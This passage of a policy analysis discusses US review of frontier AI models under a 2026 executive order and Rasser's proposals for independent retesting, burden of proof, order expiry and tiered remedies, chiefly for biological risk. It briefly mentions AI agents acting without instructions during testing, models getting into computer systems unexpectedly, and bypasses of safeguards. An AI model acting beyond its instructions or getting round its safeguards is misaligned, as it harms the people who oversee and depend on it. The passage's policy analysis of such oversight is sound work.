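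The order does not mention biology. A protein model that could help someone design a more dangerous virus but could not hack would not count as a covered frontier model. General models such as Mythos 5 may well qualify for their hacking ability, and the government could then ask to test their biological capabilities too, but the order does not require this. Thirty days would be enough for a knowledge test or an expert review but not for a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues.

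President Trump also specified that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. HSF Kramer doubts the review is truly voluntary, because a developer that refuses to take part may fear a sudden export control. But taking part does not reliably protect a developer either. The firm says Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model and still received the June 12 letter.

The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the framework. It did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when testing would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a framework for testing hacking capabilities. The White House had still not released the document in September, when CBS News published *White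 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The later steps also concerned computer security and control of AI agents. In October, US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent acts without instructions during training or testing. On December 3, officials met six companies that had signed the administration's AI accord. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The controls it describes are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could presumably also examine biological tests, but none of the milestones Reuters lists requires this.

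### Proposed procedures

Rasser wants Congress to turn CAISI into an independent agency with protected funding and leaders who serve fixed terms. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. Congress would separately create a narrow emergency power to restrict a model, subject to court review. According to HSF Kramer, Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called in June for more regulation to block unsafe public releases of powerful models.

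Companies or politicians might capture such an agency. Rasser answers that the June order already began with a private warning from one company's chief executive to a cabinet secretary, with no public record or independent check. This is a good argument for having a procedure, but whether his procedure would work for biology depends on its details.

**Independent retesting.** Under Rasser's plan, no restriction could last unless independent testers had confirmed the finding behind it. The earlier example of 40 models shows how much this could help. BIS's test flagged 3.6 dangerous models and 7.2 harmless ones on average. Suppose another laboratory retests them with equal accuracy and makes its errors independently:

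- it flags 3.24 dangerous and 1.44 harmless models again, so a model flagged twice has a 69% chance of being dangerous, up from 33%;
- it clears 0.36 dangerous and 5.76 harmless models, so a model that passes the retest has about a 6% chance of being dangerous.

If both laboratories used the same leaked questions or the same poor prompts, their errors would coincide and the retest would add much less.

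Speed is the main difficulty. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, which he says is feasible because testers would only check a specific claim against results they already have from the pre-release review. That could work for hacking, since a tester can run an exploit and see whether it succeeds. In biology, testers could confirm within three days that a bypass makes a model answer forbidden questions, and experts could perhaps judge the answers, but finding out whether those answers help anyone in a laboratory would take longer.

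Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government. A rebuttable presumption, like the one BIS uses for certain chips, would shift it to the developer, but no one seems to have published a detailed proposal to use one for biological AI.

Who bears the burden of proof matters because the evidence is often inconclusive. If a model has a one-in-three chance of being dangerous, the government can't show that it is more likely dangerous than not, and the developer can't show that it is harmless. A presumption of control would be hardest on university groups that can't pay for tests, while Rasser's rule could let a company publish dangerous weights before the government has enough evidence. One solution would be to presume control only for unpublished weights that meet a biological screen, and to make the government prove its case before it restricts hosted access.

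In Rasser's plan, an emergency order would lapse if the government missed its deadlines, including 30 days for a written determination. This rule would prevent a temporary control from continuing indefinitely, though it would not have shortened the June order, which lasted only 18 days. Expiry also suits AI because an open model may make a control much less useful within months.

The drawback is that an order on a dangerous model might lapse because biological tests are slow. A developer would also have a reason to delay giving testers access. Congress could reduce both problems by allowing renewal based on a written interim finding, and by pausing the order's time limit while a developer withholds access.

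Rasser proposes requiring unclassified findings alongside classified risk assessments. To do this, BIS could publish its conclusion, the type of test and the comparison it used, and keep the dangerous details in a protected annex. Other developers would then have some idea of how BIS might treat their models.

Biology makes it harder to decide what to publish. From a statement that a model helps with a particular step in making a weapon, an attacker could learn which model to use and what to ask it. If BIS removed all such statements, the public version might be as uninformative as the June letter. Congress could still check the annex, because ECRA already gives the relevant committees and the Government Accountability Office access to confidential export-control information.

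**Remedies short of a ban.** Rasser matches the response to the problem:

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way around the safeguards | A fix and monitoring |
| Moderate uplift for misuse | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can get around | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

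Rasser's responses would have given Commerce options in June between leaving Fable 5 alone and cutting off every foreign national. But Rasser does not define "moderate" uplift, so officials and developers could still disagree about which response applies. The responses also assume that the developer still controls the model, and a developer cannot add logging to weights that people have already downloaded. Officials might also act on weaker evidence if the remedies were milder, because each mistake would seem less serious.

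Rasser also wants allies to take part. He suggests that governments first accept one another's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and align export controls last. That order seems right for biology. Two governments could start sharing evaluations without waiting for every member of the Australia Group to agree on a control-list entry, and their shared results might later help the group write one.
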